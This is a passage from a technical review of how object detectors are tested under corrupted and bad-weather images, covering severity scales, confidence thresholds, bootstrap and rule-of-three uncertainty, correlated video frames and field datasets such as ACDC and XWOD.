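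The project's researchers tested twelve detectors and found that corruptions involving colour changes were especially harmful. A high mAP on clean images did not guarantee robustness, and detectors based on transformers, a newer network design, missed fewer objects than the older designs. None of the earlier benchmark's 15 test corruptions shifts the colour balance, so a detector could do well on it and still fail when a faulty processor turns the picture green. Equally, a test of camera faults does not show how well a detector works in fog. The project calls its test sets COCO-C and BDD100K-C, so two quite different sets of corruptions share the name COCO-C, and their scores are not comparable.

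*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) classifies each corruption by its visible effect and by the stage at which it arises: the environment, the sensor and lens, the image processing, or the transfer of data. Blur, for example, can come from poor focus, motion or noise reduction software. Blur from poor focus varies with distance, motion blur has a direction, and blur from noise reduction is often uniform across the picture. A detector that copes with one kind of blur may fail with another, even if the pictures look alike.

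### Raising the severity until a detection fails

With five fixed levels, a tester can find that a detector works at level 2 and fails at level 3, but not where between them it failed. Pettersen and Zhu raise the strength of a corruption from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.025. For an image x, the first failure coefficient is the lowest strength at which the detector's result no longer matches its result on the clean image:

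FFC(x) = min { i : M(x) ≁ M(φ(x, i)) }

Here φ(x, i) is image x with the corruption applied at strength i, and ≁ marks a mismatch in class or box. The average over all test images is the average first failure coefficient (AFFC), and higher values are better.

Pettersen and Zhu applied seven corruptions from a software library for road images to 100 photographs, 60 from dashboard cameras and 40 from COCO. They tested Faster R-CNN, two versions of YOLO (a family of fast detectors), and a model they identify only as Detectron2, which is the name of a software library from Meta.

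| Corruption | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Rain | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Snow | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Shadow | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Sun flare | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Brightening | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Darkening | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Mean | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

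Faster R-CNN tolerated the highest level of every corruption before failing, and the newer YOLO was hardly more robust than the older one. Pettersen and Zhu treat Faster R-CNN's average first failure in fog, 0.70, as an operating limit above which one should expect it to fail. This is much too high for a safety limit, because the detector failed earlier on many images. The standard deviation was 0.18, so if the failures follow a bell curve, half of them happen below 0.70 and about one in six below 0.52. A safe limit would have to come from the earliest failures, and 100 images are too few to locate those well. Pettersen and Zhu do accept that the average may need to be combined with the standard deviation.

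The method also follows only the object that the detector recognises best in each image. This is likely to be a large, nearby car, so the detector could miss a distant pedestrian without affecting the score. Conversely, if fog makes the detector rank a second car above the first, the method records a failure even though the detector still finds both cars.

Some scores reflect the corruption software more than the detectors. The average confidence of all four models dropped sharply at the first step of synthetic snow, then recovered as the snow got heavier. Since the search stops at the first mismatch, an image that fails at a strength of 0.025 keeps that score even if the detector finds the object again at 0.1. In rain, confidence fell suddenly at strengths of about 0.4 and 0.6. Pettersen and Zhu conclude from patterns like these that the software does not simulate gradually worsening weather.

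The results for darkness need even more caution. The models' confidence stayed high until the darkening reached a strength of 0.90 to 0.95, and Pettersen and Zhu infer that the models can work effectively at night. But a program that only lowers pixel values leaves the image with the low noise of a daylight photograph, so robustness to this dimming is weak evidence of how they perform on real night images.

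### What a severity level measures

A severity of 3 usually stands for a setting in a program, such as the width of a blur. Becker and colleagues point out that the same level can do very different amounts of damage, even within one benchmark. They compare two programs that both offer "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5, but on scales that do not match. One, from ImageNet-C, is designed to make recognition difficult. The other, from research on how people judge picture quality, has levels that are supposed to look different to a viewer. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* reports that corruptions of the ImageNet-C kind generally lower detection scores more than those from quality research, so a detector's average over five levels depends on which set of levels the tester used.

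Becker and colleagues propose keeping the existing levels but measuring how far each corrupted image departs from the original. One of their three measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR = 10 log₁₀(L²/MSE), where L is the maximum pixel value and MSE is the mean squared difference between the two images. The others are SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and LPIPS, which compares the features a neural network extracts. They found that the levels of ImageNet-C's corruptions are unevenly spaced on these measures, and for some corruptions the measured damage does not rise regularly with the level.

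Two corruptions with the same PSNR may differ greatly in difficulty, and Becker and colleagues don't claim that their measures predict it. Michaelis and colleagues had earlier compared the size of the pixel changes with Faster R-CNN's performance on Pascal-C. The detector tended to keep more of its score under corruptions that changed the pixels more (a correlation of 0.45). Fog and brightness alter the whole picture but leave its local structure intact, whereas impulse noise alters a few pixels but greatly harms detection. SSIM did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.48 in the expected direction, but with 15 corruptions either correlation could be due to chance.

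Physical units are more useful because an operator can compare them with a weather report or a light meter. A strength of 90% on a darkening scale can't be compared this way, because the loss of light depends on how the image stores pixel values. If the darkening leaves a tenth of each pixel's value, and pixel values are proportional to light, the loss is 3.3 stops. But ordinary picture files store roughly the light raised to the power 1/2.2, so a tenth of the pixel value represents about 0.6% of the light, a loss of 7.3 stops. Pettersen and Zhu say their strengths need calibration against visibility for fog and rainfall per hour for rain before anyone can use the thresholds in practice.

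### Fog that thickens with distance

ImageNet-C creates its fog with the diamond-square algorithm, which generates a random cloud pattern. The pattern does not depend on distance, so a person at 50 m gets no more fog than one at 10 m. In real fog with 50 m visibility, the transmission is 0.55 at 10 m and 0.05 at 50 m. A uniform veil with a transmission of 0.3 would give the near person about half the proper contrast and the distant person six times the proper contrast. The test would therefore be too hard for large figures and too easy for small ones.

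Foggy Cityscapes avoids this by calculating the transmission at each pixel from depth in metres. It has three fog densities, which correspond to visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 m by the 5% definition. Michaelis and colleagues ran Faster R-CNN, trained on clear Cityscapes images, on all three. AP fell from 36.4 on clean images to 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7. The detector lost almost half its score at a visibility of 150 m, which is still three times the visibility in the example above.

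Most collections have no depth measurements, so researchers estimate depth from the picture. Pouladi and colleagues did this in July 2026 to test how well cameras can detect and follow small drones against the sky. They used a neural network called MiDaS to estimate relative depth on a scale from 0 (near) to 1 (far). At a depth of 1, the lightest of their five fogs (β = 0.4) transmits 67% of the light and the densest (β = 3.6) transmits 3%.

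This fog thickens with distance, but not quite as real fog would, because MiDaS estimates something close to the inverse of distance. If 10 m is the near end of the scale and the sky is the far end, a drone at 40 m has a depth of about 0.75 and one at 80 m about 0.88, whereas in real fog the attenuation exponent would double from 40 m to 80 m. Errors in the depth estimate also affect the fog. If the network misses a drone that covers only a few pixels and assigns it the depth of the sky, the program puts too much fog over it.

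Pouladi and colleagues trained three sizes of the YOLO11 detector to find drones in clean images, then tested them on clean and foggy versions of the same pictures. Recall fell much more sharply than precision, so fog mainly caused missed drones rather than false detections. In severe fog, the mAP averaged over strict and lenient thresholds fell further than mAP50, which suggests the boxes also fitted less well.

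They then ran the detectors on videos and linked the detections from frame to frame with a tracking program. Their main tracking score is multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA):

MOTA = 1 − (misses + false positives + identity switches) / true objects

Each term is a total over all frames. An identity switch occurs when the tracker confuses one object with another. The table shows some results for detectors trained on clean images and used with the ByteTrack tracker. The detectors, from smallest to largest, are YOLO11n, YOLO11s and YOLO11m.

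| Video and detector | Clean | β = 0.4 | β = 1.6 | β = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video 02, YOLO11n | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Video 02, YOLO11s | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Video 06, YOLO11n | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Video 06, YOLO11m | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Video 10, YOLO11m | −0.23 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Light fog does almost no harm in the first two videos, and the densest fog ruins every result. At densities in between, the outcome depends on the detector. At β = 1.6, YOLO11n loses the drone in video 02 most of the time, while YOLO11s still follows it almost perfectly. The choice of tracker matters much less, since switching to BoT-SORT changes no value in the table by more than 0.09.

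In video 10, MOTA rises from −0.23 in clear air towards zero in dense fog, most likely because the detector reported very little in the fog and so produced fewer false positives. The negative score means that the system made more errors in clear air than there were objects to find. A system that reports nothing has a MOTA of exactly 0, because its misses equal the number of true objects, so a rise towards zero doesn't have to mean better tracking.

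### Blur and the size of the target

A tester who adds blur has to decide whether to fix its length in pixels or scale it to the size of the picture or the target. A blur of 10 pixels is 6% of the height of a person 170 pixels tall, but 29% for a person 34 pixels tall. The same setting can be mild for one person and severe for another in the same picture, which is probably why blur scaled to the picture gave such uneven results in AegisBench.

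A fixed blur length is correct for camera shake, but blur from people's own movement should scale with their size in the image. In both cases, stating the blur length as a share of each person's height makes results from different image collections easier to compare.

### Several corruptions at once

Michaelis et al. and Becker et al. apply one corruption at a time, which keeps the cause of a failure clear. In real conditions, several corruptions tend to occur together. For example, images taken on a dark street have noise, motion blur from the longer exposure, and heavier compression losses.

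Testing each condition separately can miss a failure that occurs only when conditions are combined. In the fog example, fog reduces the difference in brightness between the coat and the wall from 80 to 13. Suppose the noise is 2 in a good picture and 10 in a dark one after software has restored the brightness, and a detector needs a difference at least three times the noise. The ratio of difference to noise is 80/10, or 8, with noise alone and 13/2, or 6.5, with fog alone, so the detector passes both tests. With fog and noise together, the ratio is 13/10, or 1.3, and the detector fails.

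Testing every combination is impractical. Fifteen corruptions form 105 pairs, and with five severities per corruption, the pairs alone require 2,625 test conditions, compared with 75 for single corruptions. A tester can instead choose a few likely pairs, such as fog and noise, and test the model on four versions of each image: clean, fog only, noise only and both. The difference between the combined performance loss and the sum of the separate losses measures how strongly the two corruptions interact.

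The order of the corruptions also matters. Fog forms in front of the camera and noise arises in the sensor, so the program should add the fog first. If it adds fog to a noisy picture, the fog formula reduces the noise along with the contrast, which makes the test image too easy. Applying a single corruption can also introduce a second. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that ImageNet-C stores its images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so its noisy images also have slight compression damage.

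### Labels for people nobody can see

Keeping the original labels stops making sense when the corruption is strong enough to erase the target. In 50 m visibility, the transmission at 100 m is 0.0025. The difference of 80 between the coat and the wall shrinks to 0.2, and rounding to whole numbers removes nearly all of it. The label still marks a person there, so every detector scores a miss. Pettersen and Zhu think there may also be nothing left to detect in their darkest images.

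Suppose a test set shows 100 people, dense fog completely hides 40 of them, and a detector finds 45 of the other 60. Its recall is 0.45 with the original labels and 0.75 if the tester removes the labels for the hidden people. The lower figure matters to a driver because a hidden pedestrian is still in the road. The higher figure measures how well the detector uses the information left in the image. A large gap between the two means that a better detector would help less than a different sensor or a lower speed.

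The higher figure requires a rule for who counts as visible. A tester can set a minimum contrast relative to the noise, or ask annotators who haven't seen the clean images to search the corrupted ones for people. The rule must not depend on the detector's own results, since removing the people it missed would raise its recall to 1. The tester should also count false positives. Otherwise, a detector could raise its recall without penalty by reporting people at random in the fog.

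## Scoring a detector when conditions worsen

A tester with a set of corrupted images still has to choose a confidence threshold, decide which scores to report and estimate how uncertain those scores are, and each choice can change the result. AegisBench is a useful worked example because Vinaykumar and Kamasani explain their choices and publish the score for every condition. Their study is a preprint from November 2026 and has not been peer reviewed.

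Three detectors are tested on finding people in drone images from two collections. HERIDAL contains high-altitude photographs of wilderness, each 4,000 × 3,000 pixels, and its test set has 101 images showing 337 people. SARD contains frames from lower-altitude videos of actors playing lost or injured people, and its test set has 862 images of 640 × 640 pixels showing 1,097 people. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them, YOLOv11 does both in one pass, and RT-DETR is a transformer.

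Nine corruptions imitate conditions during or after four kinds of disaster:

- floods: sun glint, muddy water and standing water
- wildfires: smoke and the orange tint of firelight
- storms: rain, motion blur and low light
- earthquakes: dust

Each corruption has three severities, so each test set has 27 corrupted versions and one clean version. Testing three detectors on two collections gives 168 conditions.

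For most corruptions, Vinaykumar and Kamasani check on 20 images that a measurable property, such as contrast, changes steadily from one severity to the next. This puts the severities of one corruption in order, but it doesn't make different corruptions comparable. The strongest smoke and the strongest dust leave almost the same contrast, yet YOLOv11 finds 39% of the people in SARD through the smoke and 6% through the dust.

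### A threshold set in advance

For each detector and collection, Vinaykumar and Kamasani choose the confidence threshold that gives the highest F1 on clean validation images. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so it is high only when both are high. They keep that threshold for all 28 conditions. A search team also has to keep its threshold fixed, because re-tuning it for the day's smoke would require images of that smoke and knowledge of where the people in them were.

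The thresholds range from 0.30 for YOLOv11 on SARD to 0.99 for Faster R-CNN on HERIDAL, so a single threshold for all detectors would be unfair to some of them. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) found that the highest acceptable threshold varied greatly even between training runs of the same network design, so testers have to set it for each trained model.

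Because a fixed threshold can make a failure look worse than it is, Vinaykumar and Kamasani also report mAP50, which does not depend on that threshold. On HERIDAL in moderate rain, RT-DETR has a recall of 0.217 but an mAP50 of 0.497, so it must have produced usable detections below the threshold for many of the people it missed. At the mildest low-light level, its recall is zero and its mAP50 falls from 0.835 to 0.001, so no threshold would have made it usable.

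Vinaykumar and Kamasani conclude from such results in low light that the detections are absent rather than scored below the threshold. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because mAP50 also approaches zero when correct boxes exist but rank below many false ones. An operator could not use the output in either case.

Re-tuning the threshold for each condition may gain little. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, ran one person detector on clean images and on images with 17 kinds of degradation. The best threshold was about 0.27 on clean images and about 0.05 under heavy pixelation. But using each condition's best threshold raised the average F1 only from 0.641 to 0.662.

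F1 hardly improves because a lower threshold adds false alarms along with correct detections. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured this trade-off on road images from BDD100K. A detector whose threshold was calibrated on clear days to miss at most 20% of objects missed 28% to 36% at night. Separate thresholds for night images brought the misses back within the limit, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Recall at a re-tuned threshold therefore means little unless the tester also reports the false alarms.

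### Bootstrap intervals

A recall of 0.745 on 101 images would have been somewhat different on another 101 images. Vinaykumar and Kamasani estimate this uncertainty with a bootstrap:

1. Draw 101 images at random from the 101 test images, returning each one before the next draw. Some images then appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute recall on the resulting set.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and sort the results.
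4. Take the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile as the 95% interval.

For Faster R-CNN on clean HERIDAL images, the bootstrap interval is 0.664 to 0.829. The usual formula, which treats the 337 people as independent trials, would give a narrower interval of about 0.70 to 0.79. The bootstrap interval is wider because the bootstrap resamples whole images, and people in the same photograph share its light, terrain and viewing height. One image shows 18 people. Judging by the widths of the two intervals, the 337 people provide about as much information as 107 independent ones.

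These intervals do not account for variation between training runs. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained YOLOv11 on SARD three times with different random seeds, recall in the mildest low light was 0.184, 0.200 and 0.234. The first run's bootstrap interval is 0.157 to 0.212, so the third run's recall falls outside it. A small difference between two detectors in low light could therefore come from their random seeds.

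### Uneven losses

The table gives the lowest and highest recall of the three detectors at the strongest setting of each corruption.

| Corruption | HERIDAL | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 0.745–0.792 | 0.879–0.891 |
| Sun glint | 0.614–0.682 | 0.629–0.666 |
| Standing water | 0.326–0.472 | 0.459–0.495 |
| Muddy water | 0.024–0.163 | 0.074–0.191 |
| Smoke | 0.148–0.407 | 0.303–0.391 |
| Firelight tint | 0.086–0.401 | 0.099–0.407 |
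| Dust | 0.071–0.104 | 0.050–0.160 |
| Rain | 0.003–0.056 | 0.778–0.855 |
| Motion blur | 0.000–0.003 | 0.329–0.478 |
| Low light | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Low light has the most extreme effect. After a loss of 4.47 stops, none of the three detectors finds anyone in either collection, although their recall on clean images ranges from 0.745 to 0.891.

In rain, the detectors lose 4% to 11% of their clean recall on SARD and nearly all of it on HERIDAL, probably because the streaks are longer on HERIDAL. The software scales streak length to the longer side of the picture, as it does for motion blur, so the strongest rain has streaks of about 120 pixels on HERIDAL and 19 on SARD. The number of streaks per megapixel is the same, so they cover roughly six times as much of a HERIDAL image, although most people in the two collections are about the same size in pixels. The difference therefore does not show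 that rain is worse for high-flying drones.

An operator would also lose time checking the false alarms that sun glint adds. On SARD, Faster R-CNN produces about three false alarms for every four images with glint, compared with one for every 26 clean images.

### Misses that leave no trace

A detector can fail to find someone by drawing the box in the wrong place or by drawing no box. To distinguish these failures, Vinaykumar and Kamasani take the people a detector finds in both the clean and the corrupted image and measure the overlap (IoU) between the two boxes. For YOLOv11 on SARD, recall falls from 0.89 to zero across the conditions, while the overlap falls only from 0.98 to 0.78. In low light, the number of people found in both images drops from 202 at the mildest setting to 8 and then to none. The remaining boxes stay close to their positions in the clean image, while the others disappear.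 Motion blur on HERIDAL is an exception, with an overlap of 0.62 among the 34 people YOLOv11 still finds at the mildest setting.

This measure is weak because it leaves out any box that drifts too far to count as a correct detection, and the person is counted as missed. But each of these boxes would also add a false positive, and Vinaykumar and Kamasani report that sun glint is the only corruption that adds many false positives. Most of the missing boxes therefore probably disappeared rather than moved.

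Changes of background can produce the same pattern. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) placed unaltered objects from COCO on new backgrounds. Across five detectors, misses rose by 90% to 227% when the new background was a natural scene, and false positives fell by 33% to 61%. *ContextShift* concludes that the detectors mostly failed to form a valid candidate box, rather than giving the right box a low score. Lowering the score threshold cannot recover an object that has no candidate box. The study did not test weather, and the RT-DETR results in moderate rain show that detectors can still form valid candidates in some conditions.

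AP did not always fall when a detector detected fewer objects. When Zlotnikov and colleagues replaced the background with a plain colour, a YOLO detector detected at least 9% fewer objects per image, but its AP rose by about 5%.

Missing boxes are harder for an operator to notice than misplaced ones. An image with no boxes looks the same whether nobody is there or the detector missed everyone. Taylor and colleagues likewise write that in driving, "a miss leaves no trace at run time".

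Suppose there is a 10% chance that a missing person is in a particular image, and the detector produces no false alarms. With a recall of 0.89, an image without boxes lowers that chance to about 1%, so the team can reasonably search elsewhere. With a recall of zero, the chance is still 10%, and the team has no new reason to cross off the area. To tell these cases apart, the team needs to know the recall in the current conditions or have a separate warning that the camera's images are no longer usable.

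### Weak detector or lost signal

A recall of zero may mean that the detector failed to use the information in the image, or that the image no longer contained enough. At the mildest low-light setting, a loss of 1.60 stops, RT-DETR finds none of the people in HERIDAL, but Faster R-CNN finds 45% of them in the same images, so RT-DETR is clearly at fault.

At 4.47 stops, all three detectors find nobody, so comparing them no longer helps. The noise settings give some indication of how degraded the images are. Vinaykumar and Kamasani multiply the light by 0.045 and add read noise with a standard deviation of 0.028. If both figures use a scale on which the brightest possible pixel is 1, as the order of the steps suggests, a white pixel is only 1.6 times the standard deviation of the noise. At the mildest setting, the figures are 0.33 and 0.010, a ratio of 33. From the mildest setting to this one,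 the light falls by a factor of 7 and the ratio by a factor of about 20.

The ratio falls so steeply because the software also raises the read noise, which stays roughly constant in a real sensor as the scene gets darker. The strongest setting is therefore probably noisier than a dusk photograph from a good camera, so the zero result is weaker evidence about real dusk than a reader might assume from the figure of 4.47 stops.

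Some signal probably still remains. If a coat has a brightness of 0.3 and the ground 0.2 before the loss, they differ by 0.0045 afterwards, about a sixth of the read noise in a single pixel. Averaged over 1,000 pixels, a plausible area for a person in these images, the difference is about five times the remaining noise. The person's outline could be just detectable, though the limbs would not be. Retraining the detectors on milder darkness also recovered part of the lost recall, which it could not have done if no signal remained.

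Vinaykumar and Kamasani propose removing the noise, the dimming and the blue tint one at a time while keeping the average brightness the same. This would show which one causes the failure.

They also tested YOLOv11, trained on SARD, on real night images. They took the 300 darkest images from a test set of VisDrone, a drone image dataset, and confirmed by eye that each showed dusk or night. The detector found 2 of the 759 people. If each person is treated as an independent trial, the 95% interval for recall is about 0.03% to 1%, so chance cannot explain the poor result.

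Darkness may not explain all of the failure either. VisDrone's night images show cities with artificial light, and the people in them differ from SARD's actors in size and surroundings, so the detector might also do badly on VisDrone in daylight. If it found 60% of the people in daytime pictures of the same places, darkness would be the main cause, but if it found only 2%, the unfamiliar scenes would account for nearly all of the failure. Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not run this comparison, but they name it as the first check to add.

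### How many trials a claim needs

The bootstrap cannot estimate uncertainty when measured recall is zero. Every image in the test has a recall of zero, so every resampled set does too, and the interval runs from 0 to 0. Vinaykumar and Kamasani note that this follows from the method, but they also mention that all 1,000 resamples agree, which adds no evidence. A zero-width interval would mean that recall is certainly zero, which no finite test can establish.

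A direct calculation gives a more useful limit. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, since a higher failure rate would make a perfect record even less likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability* (Darby, 2010), a Sandia National Laboratories report on testing nuclear weapons, gives this formula. For large n, p is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report a series of more than 30 patients without complications.

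| Trials without a failure | Exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% | 1.0% |

A system can succeed in three trials out of three and still fail more often than it works, which matters for vehicle tests with only a few runs per condition. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 successes in a row. If one trial fails, the total rises to 473 trials. A tester should fix the number of trials beforehand, because adding trials until the bound looks good overstates the confidence.

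The same calculation works when every trial fails. Finding none of HERIDAL's 337 people puts an upper bound on recall of about 0.9% if the people are independent, or about 2.8% if they provide only as much information as 107 independent people. Either way, recall at this setting is far below the clean value of at least 74.5%.

When a detector finds some people and misses others, the width of the interval around its measured recall depends mainly on the number of trials. If the true recall is 0.8, a tester needs about 250 independent people to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, and about 1,000 to estimate it to within 2.5.

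### Why video frames are not independent

A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 299 frames in about 10 seconds. Finding a pedestrian in all of them does not show that a detector's failure rate is below 1%. The pedestrian's clothing, the background and the fog hardly change between frames, so a detector that succeeds or fails in the first frame will probably do the same in the others.

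*Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) shows how misleading it can be to assume that a detector's misses are independent. In its example from KITTI, a detector loses a car for three frames and then finds it again. Suppose a tracking program starts with a 99.9% probability that the car exists and assumes that the detector misses it in 5% of frames, independently. Three misses in a row would then have a probability of 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, and the program would lower its estimate to 11%. If the program instead assumes that misses tend to persist, the estimate is 87.5%, because a second and third miss add little evidence after the first.

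A rough correction replaces the number of frames with a smaller effective number. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives this as about k/(2τ), where k is the number of frames and τ is the correlation time, the number of frames over which the correlation falls to about 37%. A 10-minute video at 30 frames per second has 18,000 frames. If the correlation time is 2 seconds, or 60 frames, the video counts as about 150 independent frames. With no misses, the upper bound on the failure rate is then 2%, not the 0.017% obtained by treating all 18,000 frames as independent. Even 2% is too low if the video shows the same person throughout, because that person's build and clothing stay the same however long the recording lasts.

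For moving cars, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated*, suggest counting one frame per 1 to 10 m driven. They assumed this range rather than measuring it. At 50 km/h and 30 frames per second, counting one frame per 10 m keeps about one frame in 22. The rule does not apply to a hovering drone, which can record for an hour from the same spot.

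The bootstrap can account for the correlation between images from the same video by drawing whole videos instead of single images. *Prediction or Persistence* (2026), a study of models that predict what happens next in a video, compared the two methods on 27,000 trials from 704 videos. For one model, drawing whole videos increased the margin of error from 0.53 to 1.12 percentage points, so the 27,000 trials gave about as much precision as 6,000 independent ones.

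Vinaykumar and Kamasani account for this similarity when they split SARD into training and test images, by keeping frames with related file names together. But their bootstrap still draws single images, so the intervals for SARD are probably too narrow.

Corrupted copies of the same image need similar care. Becker and colleagues tested their person detector on 85,800 images that software had made from 1,650 originals. Their bootstrap therefore resamples the originals and keeps all the versions of each one together.

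The timing of misses matters as well as their number. A recall of 90% over 300 frames could mean 30 scattered misses or, at 30 frames per second, a one-second gap during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 m. In driving simulations, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the length of gaps affected collisions much more than the share of frames with a detection. Once that share passed about 75%, raising it further did not prevent more collisions. Tests on video should therefore report the longest run of missed frames as well as recall.

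### Reporting each condition

Like mPC, an average over these corruptions hides differences that an operator needs to know. On HERIDAL, average recall over the nine corruptions at their strongest settings is similar for Faster R-CNN (0.18), RT-DETR (0.19) and YOLOv11 (0.21). But YOLOv11 finds 41% of the people in smoke and 15% in firelight, while Faster R-CNN finds 15% in smoke and 40% in firelight.

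Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend reporting recall for each named condition at the threshold the system will use in the field, along with precision and a threshold-free score. For blur and rain, they also recommend reporting the size of the image and of the people in it. The number of false alarms per image is also useful, because precision is undefined when a detector reports nothing.

The same table should also show how much independent evidence supports each score. Zero recall on 337 people in 101 photographs is much stronger evidence than zero recall on 337 frames of one person, although both would appear as 0.000.

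## Field recordings and fog chambers

Corruption software leaves out much of what real fog, rain and darkness do to an image, so testers also need pictures taken in real conditions. Field datasets contain pictures from roads and other outdoor places in uncontrolled weather. In a fog or rain chamber, testers can create and measure the weather while keeping everything else the same, but only over short distances and usually with a dummy in place of a person.

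### What a field score mixes together

Researchers gather field images by driving through bad weather, leaving a camera running in one place, or searching photo archives and video sites. Annotators label the images by hand, and testers compare a detector's score on them with its score on clear-weather images.

As with the night scenes in nuScenes, the difference between the two scores also reflects any changes in place, traffic, season or camera. To separate the effect of place from that of weather, a tester needs pictures of the same roads in clear weather.

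Distance can also add to the difference if the foggy pictures happen to show nearer or farther objects than the clear ones. *DSERT RoLL* (2026), a driving dataset with several kinds of sensor, checks for this and finds that all six of its weather conditions, from clear air to heavy snow, appear across the range of distances up to 70 m.

Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues drove more than 10,000 km in northern Europe to record an early large collection for *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019). Their car carried a camera, lidar, radar, a thermal camera and a gated camera, which sends out infrared pulses and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance returns. This cuts out most of the light that nearer fog scatters back. All the sensors recorded the same scenes, so testers can compare their performance in fog. Foggy and clear drives differ in more than weather, however, so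 comparing them does not isolate the effect of fog.

*ACDC* removes most of the difference in location between bad-weather and clear-weather pictures. Its researchers drove the same Swiss routes in both and used GPS to match each foggy, dark, rainy or snowy picture with a clear one taken from nearly the same spot. Each bad-weather drive had only one of the four conditions, so the foggy drives took place by day, without rain or snow. The dataset has 4,006 labelled pictures, about 1,000 for each condition.

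The two drives don't match exactly, because the cars and pedestrians differ. Some recordings for low-light pose estimation avoid this problem by capturing a dark and a bright picture at the same moment. The camera was also outside the windscreen at night and in clear weather but behind it in fog, rain and snow, so the glass could partly explain a lower score in fog.

The clear views also improve the labels. Annotators first label only what they can identify in the bad-weather picture. They then use the clear view and the rest of the bad-weather video to add and correct labels, and a mask marks the pixels whose labels changed. A tester can score a model on every labelled pixel or only on those that a person could identify from the picture alone. This solves much of the problem of labelling things nobody can see, but each picture takes 3.3 hours to label. It helps less with pedestrians than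 with buildings, because a pedestrian in the fog had gone by the time the car returned in clear weather. *ACDC* tests semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, rather than detection with boxes.

### XWOD: seven kinds of extreme weather

*XWOD* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a much more varied dataset for detectors. Released in May 2026, it has 10,010 real images with 42,924 boxes around cars, people, trucks, motorcycles, bicycles and buses. The images come from public archives, video sites and donated dashcam footage. Besides rain, snow, fog, and haze or dust, they show floods, tornadoes and wildfires, which Chen and colleagues believe no earlier detection dataset of real images had included.

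XWOD has no clear-weather pictures, so a score on it does not measure how much the weather reduced a detector's accuracy. Annotators labelled only objects they could recognise with confidence and left out heavily obscured silhouettes, which also makes the test easier where the weather is worst. Missing a pedestrian deep in smoke therefore does not lower a detector's score, and finding one may count as a false positive.

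Chen and colleagues trained three generations of YOLO in five sizes each. The medium version of YOLOv8, the oldest generation, had the best mAP50, at 54.7%. The best scores of YOLOv11 and YOLOv26 were 53.8% and 54.0%. The largest version scored one to two points below the medium one in YOLOv8 and YOLOv11, and only 0.3 points above it in YOLOv26. Chen and colleagues conclude that varied training data matters more than model size, but they did not vary the data. The 6,206 training images may also have been too few for the larger models, and gaps of one or two points could come from differences between training runs.

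The table shows the results for the medium version of YOLOv11. Box area is the mean share of the picture that a labelled object covers.

| Condition | Images | Box area | mAP50 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 1,164 | 1.9% | 69.0% | 0.58 |
| Rain | 665 | 2.4% | 60.5% | 0.62 |
| Flooding | 5,151 | 3.7% | 42.9% | 0.44 |
| Snow | 1,203 | 2.1% | 38.5% | 0.32 |
| Haze, sand or dust | 560 | 2.6% | 29.9% | 0.35 |
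| Fog | 306 | 3.3% | 23.5% | 0.22 |
| Wildfire | 961 | 5.9% | 17.9% | 0.15 |

The detector finds fewer than one in six labelled objects in wildfire pictures and about one in five in fog. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to lost contrast, which fits the physics of smoke and fog. Small object size does not explain the failures, since wildfire pictures have the largest bounding boxes on average and tornado pictures the smallest.

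The ranking is still a poor guide to how much each kind of weather degrades an image. The tornado is visible in the tornado pictures, so the air between it and the camera must be fairly clear. A flood changes the scene more than the air. The mix of labelled objects also varies, with people making up 32% in flood pictures but 6% in snow pictures.

The fog pictures also contain few motorcycles and bicycles, about nine and four judging by the class shares. The test set, roughly a fifth of the dataset, would then have about two of the motorcycles and one of the bicycles. Because mAP gives all six classes equal weight, a third of the fog score could depend on these three objects.

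The scores for single conditions may also come from separate models, one per condition. The results list a final training loss for each condition, and the scores average about 43% when weighted by the number of images, whereas the same design scores 53.8% on the whole test set. If Chen and colleagues did train separate models, the fog model learned from only about 190 images, and its low score partly reflects a lack of training data.

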